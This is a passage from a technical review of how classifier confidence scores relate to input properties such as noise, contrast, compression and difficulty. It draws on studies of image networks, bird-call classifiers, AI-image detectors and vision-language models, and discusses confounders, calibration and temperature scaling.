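Neural networks show the same pattern. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) trained 25 copies each of a small four-layer network and two much deeper ones, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, to judge which way striped patterns tilt. The first experiment used a single patch covered in visual noise. For the four-layer network, they raised the contrast from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.15 and the noise from 0.42 to 0.82 to 1.21, which kept accuracy near 70%. The second experiment used eight patches with varying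 tilts, and the third used a pair of overlaid patterns. In all three experiments, every type of network was more confident at the highest level than at the lowest, although accuracy did not differ detectably.

In a pool of such images, noise would correlate positively with confidence even though contrast rose along with it. Comparing images on which the network is equally accurate would not help, because accuracy was already equal.

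Shekhar and Rahnev traced the effect to the networks' last layer. At higher levels, the outputs for the two classes moved further apart on average but also spread out more. Their overlap stayed about the same, which kept accuracy steady, but more outputs reached extreme values, which the networks convert into high confidence. When the researchers changed one property at a time, contrast mainly affected the separation and variability mainly affected the spread.

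The networks were badly overconfident, but this did not cause the effect. Correction lowered the four-layer network's mean confidence from 0.968 to 0.737, and the effect remained.

The networks differed from people in another task, which was to judge whether eight coloured patches were on average more red or more blue. The networks became more confident when the colour grew both stronger and more variable, whereas earlier experiments had found that people become less confident.

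What a network saw in training can also decide the sign. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, gave networks a separate output and trained it to predict whether their answer was right. They then compared confidence on high-contrast, high-noise images with confidence on low-contrast, low-noise ones, at equal accuracy. For handwritten digits, they repeated the comparison with 100 networks under each of four kinds of training:

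| What varied in training | Confidence on high-contrast, high-noise images |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | 0.05 higher |
| Contrast only | 0.27 higher |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | No detectable difference |

The networks learned to tie their confidence to whichever property varied in training, contrast or noise, because that property predicted whether an answer would be right. A correlation between contrast and confidence may therefore reflect the range of contrast in the training data, which outsiders studying a commercial classifier seldom know.

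### Calibration on corrupted inputs

Guo and colleagues' 2017 work made overconfidence in neural networks widely known. Recent studies have measured how damaged inputs affect calibration. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested several correction methods on CIFAR-100-C, a standard set of small photos with added blur, noise and other damage. Calibration error rose steadily with the severity of the damage for every method, including the paper's own.

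Which model is best calibrated depends on the type of image damage as well as its severity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 16 image models on satellite pictures. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated under all but the lightest simulated cloud, but ranked in the middle under motion blur. A finding that one model's confidence is more reliable than another's under cloud may therefore not apply to blur.

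A classifier can lose calibration without losing as much of its ability to separate classes. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image models, two models still separated the classes of skin images well when the images were corrupted, but their expected calibration errors rose by about 0.11 and 0.09. Across 43 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between loss of discrimination and loss of calibration was only 0.63.

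*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared image corruption with unfamiliar subtypes of the classes a network was trained on, such as a dog breed missing from its training photos. It adjusted the severity of each corruption until accuracy fell by as much as it did for the unfamiliar subtypes. Corruption then lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, and unfamiliar subtypes by only 9.9. A researcher who judged the two by confidence alone would think that corruption did much more harm.

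Some kinds of image damage also make confidence a poorer guide to errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a network's answers stayed the same under six mild edits, such as a small rotation or slight blur. On undamaged images, this consistency test was worse than the confidence score at detecting errors, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it added information beyond the confidence score, and it added more where the network was more overconfident. Rohlfs (2022), in *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks with applications to image resolution*, found that confidence generally rose with accuracy, except on the most heavily pixelated images.

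### Saturation and the choice of scale

Probabilities can't go above 1, so a confident network has little room to become more confident. For two classes, the confidence score depends only on the *logit margin* $m$, the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

This curve is steep near 0.5 and almost flat near 1, and the flattening is called saturation. Lowering the margin from 2 to 0 reduces confidence from 0.881 to 0.500, but lowering it from 8 to 6 reduces confidence only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. If blur occurs mainly in hard photos and dim light mainly in easy ones, blur may seem to matter far more than dim light, even though each lowers the margin by 2.

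An average effect can even have opposite signs on the two scales. Suppose sharpening raises the margin from 8 to 12 on half of the photos and lowers it from 2 to 1 on the other half. The mean margin rises by 1.5, but mean confidence falls by about 0.075, because the gains occur where the curve of confidence against margin is nearly flat.

Probabilities and margins are both valid measures, but they suit different purposes. Probabilities are suitable for estimating how often a system will fall below a confidence threshold. Margins are usually better for comparing how strongly two properties affect the network, because an effect of a given size changes the margin by the same amount whatever the starting confidence. With more than two classes, one can also use the *log-odds*, $\ln\left(c/(1-c)\right)$, which takes account of all the rival classes instead of only the runner-up.

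Spearman's coefficient avoids part of the problem because, in a two-class model, inputs have the same order by margin as by confidence, so the coefficient is the same on both scales. But the scores keep this order only if the software stores enough digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so all inputs with larger margins are tied. Anyone using Spearman's coefficient should check how many scores are tied at the top.

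### Temperature can reorder inputs

The usual correction for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues popularised. It divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted class never changes. Researchers usually choose $T$ by fitting it to labelled examples. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) also shows that applying the formula to the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same result, so an outsider who receives every class probability can rescale the scores without the logits.

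Researchers often assume that temperature can't change which inputs have the highest confidence. Kalita and Singh, for example, write that it leaves the ranking unchanged. For two classes this is true, because temperature only stretches or shrinks the margin. With more classes it can fail, as two invented photos and a ten-class network show:

| Photo | Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.25$ |
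|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 2 and nine 0s | 0.45 | 0.997 |
| Sharp | 3, 2.2 and eight very low | 0.69 | 0.961 |

The blurred photo has nine weak rivals to the predicted class, and the sharp photo has one strong rival. At a temperature of 1, the nine weak rivals together get more than half of the probability. At 0.25 their share is close to zero, and confidence depends mainly on the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, which is 2 for the blurred photo and only 0.8 for the sharp one. In a dataset with equal numbers of these two photos, the correlation between blur and confidence would be −1 at the higher temperature and +1 at the lower, even though the network would give the same answers at both.

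Smaller temperature changes and fewer classes can also reorder inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example in which one input scores higher than another at a temperature of 1 (0.576 to 0.512) but lower at a temperature of 3 (0.411 to 0.428). *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) ranks three images in a four-class problem and gets a different order at each of three temperatures.

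How often this happens with real classifiers is less clear. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that it affects a vanishingly small share of inputs, those whose scores tie at the chosen temperature. But a pair also changes order if its scores tie at any temperature between 1 and the chosen one, so the share may be larger. Computing the coefficient at several temperatures is an easy check. If its sign changes, whether blur appears to raise or lower confidence depends on the temperature.

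### High confidence on pixels that people can't read

Researchers tend to measure properties that people can see, but a network's confidence may depend on something else. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels remained.

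A ResNet20 network classified 92.48% of these fragments correctly, compared with 92.52% of full images. Across three types of network, mean confidence was 0.012 to 0.035 higher on the fragments than on the full images. Four people shown fragments of 100 photos got an average of 19.2% right, whereas people typically get about 94% of the full images right.

Which pixels are kept matters more than how many. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% instead, the networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Masking 95% of a photo can raise a network's confidence or reduce its accuracy to chance, so the share of the image masked has no fixed effect.

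A badly calibrated network could return 0.99 for almost anything, so Carter and colleagues tested whether high confidence on image fragments was just overconfidence. They trained new networks on fragments alone. These networks classified fragments of unseen photos with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that people can't recognise.

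The test has a weakness, however. The masking procedure uses the whole photo to choose the pixels that best support the first network's prediction, so the arrangement of those pixels may pass that prediction on to the new network. Consistent with this concern, a copy of ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own fragments correctly, but other networks trained on full images classified only 26% to 29% of them correctly. This question doesn't affect the networks' measured accuracy and confidence on their own fragments.

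If a few scattered pixels are enough for a confident answer, a visible property such as the object's size may correlate with confidence only because it tends to occur with those pixels. Even if no visible property correlates with confidence, the network may still be using the image.

### Confidence that a model states in words

Chat interfaces rarely show class probabilities, so researchers often ask a language model to state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This *stated confidence* is part of the generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two in two small models that read degraded images and found that the internal probabilities predicted errors better.

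Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, show how a correlation with stated confidence can mislead. They asked eight vision-language models whether each of 3,888 brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident the models were. About 1,200 slices came from patients treated for brain tumours and the rest from healthy volunteers. For all eight models, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness had opposite signs for patients and volunteers, although some correlations were close to zero.

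To explain this, the researchers split the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. Let $c$ be stated confidence, let $z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean confidence of "yes" and "no" answers, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ the share of each that is correct. Then

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(a_1-a_0) + q\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{yes}) + (1-q)\,\text{Cov}(c,z \mid \text{no}).$$

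The part before the first plus sign comes from differences between the two answers. The rest comes from differences within each answer, and only this part shows whether the model is more confident when a particular "yes" or "no" is right.

Gemma-4-12B's mean confidence was 0.97 for "yes" and 0.905 for "no", whether the answers were right or wrong, so the within-answer part of the correlation was close to zero. Every "yes" about a healthy volunteer counts as an error, so confidence correlated negatively with correctness in that group (−0.821). Among patients, "yes" was right more often than "no", so the correlation was positive. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because some of their averages combine the two groups, and one of the four models they could examine did not fit the pattern.

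The same formula holds if an input property replaces correctness. Suppose a model says "yes" to 40% of slices, always with confidence 0.97, and "no" to the rest, always with confidence 0.90. If 60% of the "yes" slices and 30% of the "no" slices are bright, brightness has a correlation of 0.30 with confidence, even though confidence doesn't vary among slices that get the same answer. Brightness may have affected the answers, or it may just be more common in slices with tumours. Splitting the data by answer shows that confidence differs only between answers, but it doesn't remove confounding.

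Stated confidence can also fail to reflect a property that affects the answers. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that it changed little with tumour size, even where the share of tumours a model detected nearly doubled. A researcher who looked only at confidence might conclude that size did not affect the models' answers.

Some models report almost the same confidence score every time. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six language models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a mean of 88.0 and a standard deviation of 5.2, and its correlation with correctness was 0.015. For GPT-4o the correlation was −0.273, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The test used only three texts, so these results are weak evidence of how the models behave in general.

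A narrow range of scores can weaken a correlation when rounding or unrelated variation swamps the small differences that remain. Lee attributes DeepSeek's near-zero correlation partly to this *restricted range*, but slightly overstates the point by arguing that a nearly constant score can't correlate strongly with anything. Correlation coefficients don't depend on the size of the units. A score that was always 0.89 for right answers and 0.88 for wrong ones would have a correlation of 1 with correctness, and Gemma's −0.821 came from a gap of only about 0.065. Rounding can hide such small differences. If a model rounds to the nearest 5, it reports 90 even when a property lowers its confidence from 89 to 88. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues report that most of their models gave hundreds of slices the same value, such as 0.90. It is therefore worth reporting how many distinct values a model uses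 before treating a weak correlation as evidence that it ignores a property.

### What calibration can check

Calibration can expose some of these problems if the researcher measures it separately at each level of the property, not just once over the whole dataset. For example, a *pooled observer* knows that half of the measurements have $s = 1$ and half have $s = 2$, but not which are which. It computes the correct probability for that mixture, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole dataset. But its mean confidence rises from about 0.748 on the cleaner measurements to 0.785 on the noisier ones, because the noisier ones still tend to land further from zero.

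The informed observer is perfectly calibrated on the same data and makes the same guesses, but its confidence falls. Overall calibration therefore doesn't even determine the sign of the correlation. Checking calibration at each noise level reveals the difference, since the pooled observer is underconfident by 0.09 on the cleaner measurements and overconfident by 0.09 on the noisier ones.

Comparing confidence with accuracy also helps with real classifiers. If both fall together as noise increases, the score probably reflects a real loss of evidence or a rise in difficulty. If confidence changes while accuracy stays level, as in Shekhar and Rahnev's experiments, something else is changing the score. The comparison requires a fair number of labelled inputs. With 100 images and an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy could easily be due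 to chance.

Checking the scores is more useful here than correcting them. *CRS-Bench* found that standard corrections cut calibration error by 54% to 77% but left the models' ability to separate classes almost unchanged. Fitting a separate correction at each noise level would build the noise level into the score, so any correlation between noise and the corrected score would partly reflect the correction itself.

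Even perfect calibration at every noise level doesn't show that a classifier relies on noise. Calibration means that the scores match the outcomes for the inputs as they are, whereas reliance concerns how the scores would change if the inputs did. The earlier classifier that told cats from dogs by ear shape would be perfectly calibrated at every noise level if it correctly classified 70% of cats and 90% of dogs in both noisy and clean photos. Its confidence would still correlate with noise, even though noise didn't affect it.

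## Correlations measured on natural inputs

Birds that migrate at night call as they fly, and ecologists record these calls to identify passing species. In *Towards the Automatic Classification of Avian Flight Calls for Bioacoustic Monitoring*, Salamon, Bello and colleagues (2016) trained one classifier to recognise the flight call of the White-throated Sparrow and another for that of Swainson's Thrush. They tested whether the scores were higher for calls that stood out more clearly from the background. The correlation was 0.37 for the sparrow and 0.13 for the thrush. This is an early and unusually clear use of the method, and the paper gives enough detail to examine what the two correlations mean.

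### How the researchers measured noise

The recordings came from sensors in New York City and upstate New York. Each sensor ran a simple *template detector*, which compared incoming sound with stored examples of the target call. It saved a clip of about one second whenever the match passed a threshold. An expert labelled every clip. The researchers trained the classifiers on clips from autumn 2014, nearly all of them from New York City, and tested them on clips from ten sensors in spring 2015.

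Each classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the target call and all other sounds. To turn a clip's distance from that boundary, $z$, into a probability, the researchers used *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(mz + b)}}.$$

The fitting procedure chooses the slope $m$ and the intercept $b$. Salamon and colleagues call $p$ the model's confidence, but it is a class score, the probability of the target species. The difference matters because the sparrow classifier classified 616 of the 656 sparrow calls in the test set as "other". If a clearer call raised the sparrow score from 0.1 to 0.3, confidence in the predicted class would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. Correlating noise with that confidence instead of $p$ could therefore have reversed the sign of the result.

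The input property was the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. For each clip that contained the target call, the researchers compared the average energy in the middle 150 milliseconds, where the call was, with the average energy in the rest of the clip:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{call}}}{P_{\text{background}}}.$$

A value of 10 decibels means ten times as much energy in the middle, and 0 means equal energy.

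This ratio depends on the length of the call as well as the noise. Flight calls can be as short as 50 milliseconds, and the middle 150 milliseconds of the clip contain background sound as well as the call. If the background has an energy of 1 and a call adds 10 while it lasts, a call that fills the whole 150 milliseconds has an SNR of 10.4 decibels, but an equally loud 50-millisecond call has an SNR of only 6.4 decibels.

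The denominator of the SNR is a bigger problem. The researchers trimmed every clip to its middle 150 milliseconds before classifying it, so the classifier never received the background used in the formula. A gust of wind half a second before the call lowers the measured SNR but cannot change the score. The background can correlate with the score only because noise around a call tends to resemble noise during it.

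### What 0.37 and 0.13 amount to

Squaring a correlation coefficient gives the share of the variance in the score that a straight line can account for. For the sparrow this is about 14%, and for the thrush about 2%. Most of the variation in both scores therefore reflects something else or a nonlinear relationship.

The p-values were 1.3 × 10⁻²³ for the sparrow and 0.018 for the thrush, but these only measure how surprising the correlations would be if the true values were zero. The 95% confidence intervals are more useful, running from about 0.30 to 0.43 for the sparrow and from about 0.02 to 0.24 for the thrush. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every call as independent, while many calls were recorded by the same sensor on the same night.

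The lower figure for the thrush doesn't show that its classifier copes better with noise, because a correlation coefficient depends on the range of SNRs the recordings cover. *Acoustic evaluation of a neural network* (2025) describes the chance of detecting a call as a curve that is close to 0 in heavy noise, rises through a transition zone, and is close to 1 in quiet conditions. Suppose a classifier's score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at an SNR of 5 decibels. Calls spread evenly between 0 and 10 decibels would give a correlation of 0.87, but a researcher who had only calls between 10 and 20 decibels would find no relationship, since they would all score 0.9.

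The scale of the score matters too. Most sparrow calls had low scores, where the Platt curve flattens out, so differences in SNR may have changed the distance from the boundary more than they changed the probability. A scatter plot of SNR against that distance would show this better than either coefficient.

### Other reasons for a low score

Salamon and colleagues included only calls of the target species, which ruled out the simplest confounder, the class itself. The calls still differed in other ways. To look for these differences, one of the researchers, an expert in flight calls, reviewed all 616 sparrow calls that the classifier had missed. Of these, 95% were quiet or distant, 82% had an unusual form, and 42% overlapped with another loud sound such as insects or wind. Seventy-eight percent were both quiet and unusual.

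The 78% is what one would expect if quietness and unusual form were unrelated (0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78), so it doesn't show that unusual form, rather than noise, explains the low scores. Unusual form would be a confounder only if unusual calls were quieter than ordinary ones across the whole test set. The expert reviewed only errors, so nobody knows how many of the 40 recognised calls were unusual. The review shows that unusual form is a plausible alternative explanation for the low scores, but it can't separate the effect of unusual form from that of noise.

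Noise might also cause some of the unusual form. If wind hides part of a call's rise and fall in pitch, an ordinary call may look odd to an expert. Controlling for form would then remove some of the effect of noise, because form would be a mediator.

Location seems to me a harder rival to dismiss than form.

 

Nearly all the training clips came from one city in autumn, while nine of the ten test sensors were upstate in spring. Each site has its own insects, wind and traffic. A noisy site has low SNRs, and it may also differ from the training data in other ways that lower its scores. The sensors logged the location of every clip, so a researcher could check for this by computing the correlation separately for each sensor.

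### Calls that never reached the classifier

The data include only clips that a template detector saved. Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many calls the detectors missed, because the sensors kept no other recordings. This kind of selection is common in field data, and it can distort a correlation even when every saved clip is labeled correctly.

A template detector is most likely to miss a call that is both faint and unusual. Imagine four equally common kinds of sparrow call, with these scores from the classifier:

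| Call | Ordinary form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Faint | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Loud calls have an average confidence score of 0.40, and faint ones 0.20. If the template detector misses every call that is both faint and unusual, the remaining faint calls average 0.30, and the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Missing those calls would make the classifier look less sensitive to faintness than it is, so the true correlation for the sparrow could be higher than 0.37. Losing the faintest calls also narrows the range of SNRs, which usually lowers a correlation further.

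Other field studies select inputs by their score. Many use BirdNET, a neural network that identifies more than 6,000 species, most of them birds, from three-second stretches of sound. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* (Schuster, Walston and colleagues, 2024) kept only predictions with a score of at least 0.1. In *Passive acoustic monitoring can provide insights into occupancy dynamics*, a study of spotted owls, reviewers checked only predictions that scored at least 0.989. These cut-offs suit the studies' purpose of surveying birds, but a correlation between noise and score based on such records would leave out the calls that noise had pushed below the cut-off.

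### Mixing species

Salamon and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each species. The same score can mean different things for different birds, so pooling all the scores from a classifier that covers thousands of species could mislead.

Clapp, Tingley and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, estimated the score at which a BirdNET prediction had a 95% chance of being right for each of 29 species. They ran BirdNET on recordings from Olympic National Park in Washington State, and an expert checked 200 predictions per species. The estimated score was 0.116 for the Dark-eyed Junco and 0.872 for Townsend's Warbler. The lowest was 0.022, for the Red-breasted Nuthatch, but this is an extrapolation because the researchers had set BirdNET to ignore scores below 0.1. The highest was 1, for the Black-throated Gray Warbler, and none of that bird's 220,160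 predictions passed.

Schuster and colleagues found similar differences in Nebraska. In samples of 60 predictions per species, the highest score for an incorrect prediction was 0.129 for the Red-winged Blackbird and 0.914 for the Blue Grosbeak. They state that confidence scores are not interchangeable between species.

Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Discrimination*, studied the same problem in Perch, another bird-sound classifier. They fitted a Platt curve for each of 1,147 species and found that both slope and intercept varied widely. The number of training examples for a species explained about 17% of the variation. Adding where the recordings came from and how often the species called raised this to 35%. The meaning of a score therefore depends partly on the place and on how common the bird is there, both of which can correlate with background noise.

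Pooling can even reverse a trend. Suppose noise lowers the score by 0.10 for each of two species. One lives beside streams, and 80% of its recordings are noisy. Its clean recordings score 0.90 and its noisy ones 0.80. The other lives in quiet forest, and 20% of its recordings are noisy. Its clean recordings score 0.50 and its noisy ones 0.40. With equal numbers of recordings from each species, the noisy ones average 0.72 and the clean ones 0.58, so noise appears to raise the score by 0.14. A less uneven split could hide the effect, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

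Even when species are analyzed separately, the reliability of a score can depend on other factors. For 8 of the 29 species that Clapp and colleagues checked, the date helped predict whether a BirdNET prediction was right, even after accounting for its score. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) likewise found that combining datasets can hide differences in a classifier's calibration between them.

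### Image noise or image generator

Detectors of AI-generated images raise the same difficulty, with generators in place of species. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.43 million images, combining real images and images from 42 generators, and tested how detection varies with image properties. They measured performance with the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

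For this analysis they averaged the results of 16 detectors on images from seven generators. When they sorted the images into five groups by estimated noise, the AUC rose from 0.73 in the least noisy group to 0.81 in the noisiest. But when they gave each generator equal weight within every group, the AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. This suggests that the rise came mostly from differences in the mix of generators across the groups, not from noise making generated images easier to detect.

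For example, suppose detectors have an AUC of 0.90 on one generator's images and 0.60 on another's, regardless of noise level. If the first generator supplies 40% of the generated images in the least noisy group and 70% in the noisiest, the AUC rises from 0.72 to 0.81. Weighting the two generators equally gives an AUC of 0.75 in both groups.

High-frequency energy, a measure of fine detail, behaved like noise. AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 before balancing and from 0.778 to 0.786 afterwards. Even after balancing, though, detectors did worse on the highest-resolution images, where they missed many more of the generated ones, and better on images with more objects. Gushchin and colleagues caution that resolution may be correlated with what an image depicts, so balancing the generators doesn't show that resolution itself causes the difference.

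Average AUC differed by about 0.31 between the easiest and hardest image generators, but by only 0.05 between the easiest and hardest content categories. A researcher who can control for only one of these variables should therefore control for the generator.

Balancing generators with equal weights fails when a generator has no images in some group, which is the overlap problem from the theory of adjustment. Detection AUC peaked at 0.808 for landscape images of a certain shape, compared with 0.776 to 0.787 for other shapes, but Kandinsky 5, the hardest generator to detect, had produced no images of that shape. When the researchers excluded Kandinsky 5 from every group, the peak disappeared.

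### Why a flat AUC is not a flat score

These results concern AUC rather than confidence. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the two can behave quite differently. In REALIS, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on the hardest set of images but flagged only 12% of the generated ones, because it gave almost every image a score below 0.5.

A property can also shift the scores without changing the AUC. After balancing, the AUC hardly varied with an image's attractiveness, as rated by an automatic scorer. But between the least and most attractive groups, the share of real images that detectors wrongly flagged rose from 8.8% to 16.0%, and the share of generated images they missed fell from 58.4% to 45.0%. More attractive images of both kinds got higher scores. Ricker and colleagues would call this pattern bias if an edit had produced it. On natural inputs, another property correlated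 with attractiveness could be the cause.

The flat AUC for noise is limited evidence for the same reason. Each group contains real and generated images with similar noise. If a detector treated noise as a sign of generation, it would give higher scores to both kinds of image in the noisiest group, and the AUC there might not change. The error rates are better evidence, and they were also flat for noise and fine detail. This counts against either property being a strong cue that the detectors share. Individual detectors could still rely on them, since opposite tendencies could cancel in an average of 16.

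### Compression that tracks the label

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, looked for properties that distinguish a detector's mistakes from its correct answers. Their system combines five scores from three detectors. They tested it on 2,000 face images, half real and half made by StyleGAN, an older image generator, and it misclassified 106.

Compression stood out among the seven image properties compared. The misclassified images had a median of 0.2574 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.3589 for the others, and fewer bytes per pixel generally means heavier compression. The obvious explanation is that compression erases the fine traces that detectors use.

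The researchers then checked how the files had been saved, and the results cast doubt on the explanation. In a sample of 250 images from each class, the median was 0.2399 bytes per pixel for real images and 0.4253 for generated ones. All the real images in the sample shared one set of JPEG settings and all the generated images shared another, so a program could tell the classes apart without reading the pixels.

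Real images made up 66 of the 106 mistakes but slightly under half of the correct answers. This difference alone could produce most of the gap in medians. If the file sizes of the two classes barely overlap, the median file size among the mistakes is that of a real image, while the median among the correct answers falls near the boundary between the classes. Medians of about 0.26 and 0.36 fit this well, even if compression did not affect which images within each class the system got wrong.

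The class mix probably explains only part of the difference in file size. The misclassified images' files were smaller by 0.60 standard deviations on average, and a rough calculation from the class medians suggests that the mix alone would produce a difference of no more than about 0.26. The rest might reflect compression or plain backgrounds, which also make files smaller. A good first step would be to compare misclassified and correctly classified images separately for real and generated images.

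Singh and colleagues call the link confounded and don't treat it as clean evidence about the detectors, but elsewhere in the paper they still attribute the errors to the loss of fine traces. They say it would help to save both classes again with identical settings and rescore them, but they didn't run this experiment.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors*, ran this kind of check on another collection, in which the real images came from JPEG files and the generated ones were PNG files. One of their detectors passes an image through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and treats a close match as a sign that the image was generated. Applying heavy JPEG compression to all 1,500 images appeared to improve this detector, raising its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762.

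They then repeated the test after saving every image as a high-quality JPEG. This time heavy compression raised the AUC only from 0.749 to 0.760, so the apparent benefit halved. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from one generator, BigGAN, whose AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. The correction may be incomplete, because the real images had still gone through one more round of JPEG compression than the generated ones.

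The benefit also depended on which network the detector used to compare the original image with the rebuilt one. When Zhou and Wang used a different network, heavy compression lowered the AUC on the re-saved images from 0.835 to 0.775. A second type of detector in the audit had an overall AUC of 0.692, but this combined 0.931 for BigGAN with 0.408 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is worse than guessing. With only 100 images per generator, small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

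### What natural inputs are good for

The thrush classifier shows the main strength of natural inputs, which is that they can reveal errors an experimenter wouldn't anticipate. The classifier raised 5,396 false alarms when it was run where people meant to use it. The expert who reviewed them found that 97% were spring peepers, a frog whose call closely resembles the thrush's. The training data contained other birds but no frogs. An experimenter who edited thrush recordings would probably not have thought of adding frogs, and the correlation with SNR couldn't have revealed them either, because it included only thrush calls.

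Natural inputs also show where a system is likely to fail, which can be useful before anyone knows the cause. If detectors miss more generated images at high resolution, a moderator can send high-resolution images to a human reviewer. This works even if resolution isn't the cause, as long as the association holds for future images. But the association may depend on the current mix of images. In REALIS, for example, a rule based on noise would have worked only as long as the same generators kept supplying the noisy images.

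Causes matter more when someone plans to change the inputs or the model. Salamon and colleagues suggest filtering out background noise to improve classification. A correlation of 0.37 makes this worth trying, but if unusual calls or unfamiliar sites explain most of the low scores, cleaner recordings will help less than a wider range of training examples. Mixing recorded wind into the same clear sparrow calls at several levels would show how much of the difference in scores is due to noise.

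## Input difficulty as a rival explanation

Almost any competent classifier is less confident on harder inputs, whichever features it uses. Input difficulty is the most common confounder in this kind of research because it correlates with many of the properties researchers measure. Cluttered photos often show small or half-hidden objects, for example, and noisy recordings often come from distant animals. Oddly shaped flight calls, unfamiliar recording sites and image generators whose output few detectors can spot also make inputs harder to classify.

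Suppose a classifier recognises animals by their faces and ignores the rest of the photo. In busy street scenes the animal is usually small and partly hidden, so the classifier is less confident. Busy scenes also produce larger JPEG files. File size will therefore correlate negatively with confidence, even if adding clutter behind a clear portrait would leave the score unchanged.

### Longer inputs are not always harder

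Difficulty can explain a correlation between confidence and a property only if difficulty is itself correlated with that property, which researchers sometimes assume without checking. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) checked this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence length, word rarity and grammatical complexity had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed about the label, or with how hard the pairs were for three language models to learn. All the language measures together explained less than 5% of the variation in human disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in any measure of model difficulty.

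*Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020) estimated the difficulty of each item in six text tasks using item response theory, which infers difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many test-takers. The Spearman correlation between difficulty and sentence length was 0.21 for judging sentiment, −0.19 for spotting paraphrases, and between −0.09 and 0.03 for the other four tasks.

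These datasets contain mostly short texts, so length may affect difficulty more in whole documents. But if length correlates with confidence on a task like SNLI, difficulty is probably not the reason.

### Ways to measure difficulty

Researchers measure difficulty in several ways, each with its own weakness:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human disagreement | Several people label each input | A few labels give a noisy estimate |
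| Human selection frequency | People pick out the images that match a class name | A clear photo of an unusual example may score low |
| Order of learning | Record when a network starts to classify each input correctly and keeps doing so | It describes training, not the finished model |
| Error across models | Count how many models get each input wrong | Models may share the same weaknesses |

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, added a measure of difficulty taken from inside the network. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose internal representations were closest to the input's and took their majority class. An input's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer at which this class matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in every later layer. Clear, typical images tend to have low depth. Depth in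 one network also predicted how much 24 separately trained networks agreed about an image, so it doesn't only reflect the peculiarities of that one network.

Difficulty measures taken from models mostly agree with each other. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared a range of these measures on CIFAR-10 images, averaging most of them over 40 training runs of one network. A single factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. Individual runs were much less reliable. Even with averages of five runs, 5% to 20% of the images switched between the easy half and the hard half when the researchers used a second set of five runs. Scores also depended on the type of network, and those for eight well-chosen images were enough to tell two network designs apart.

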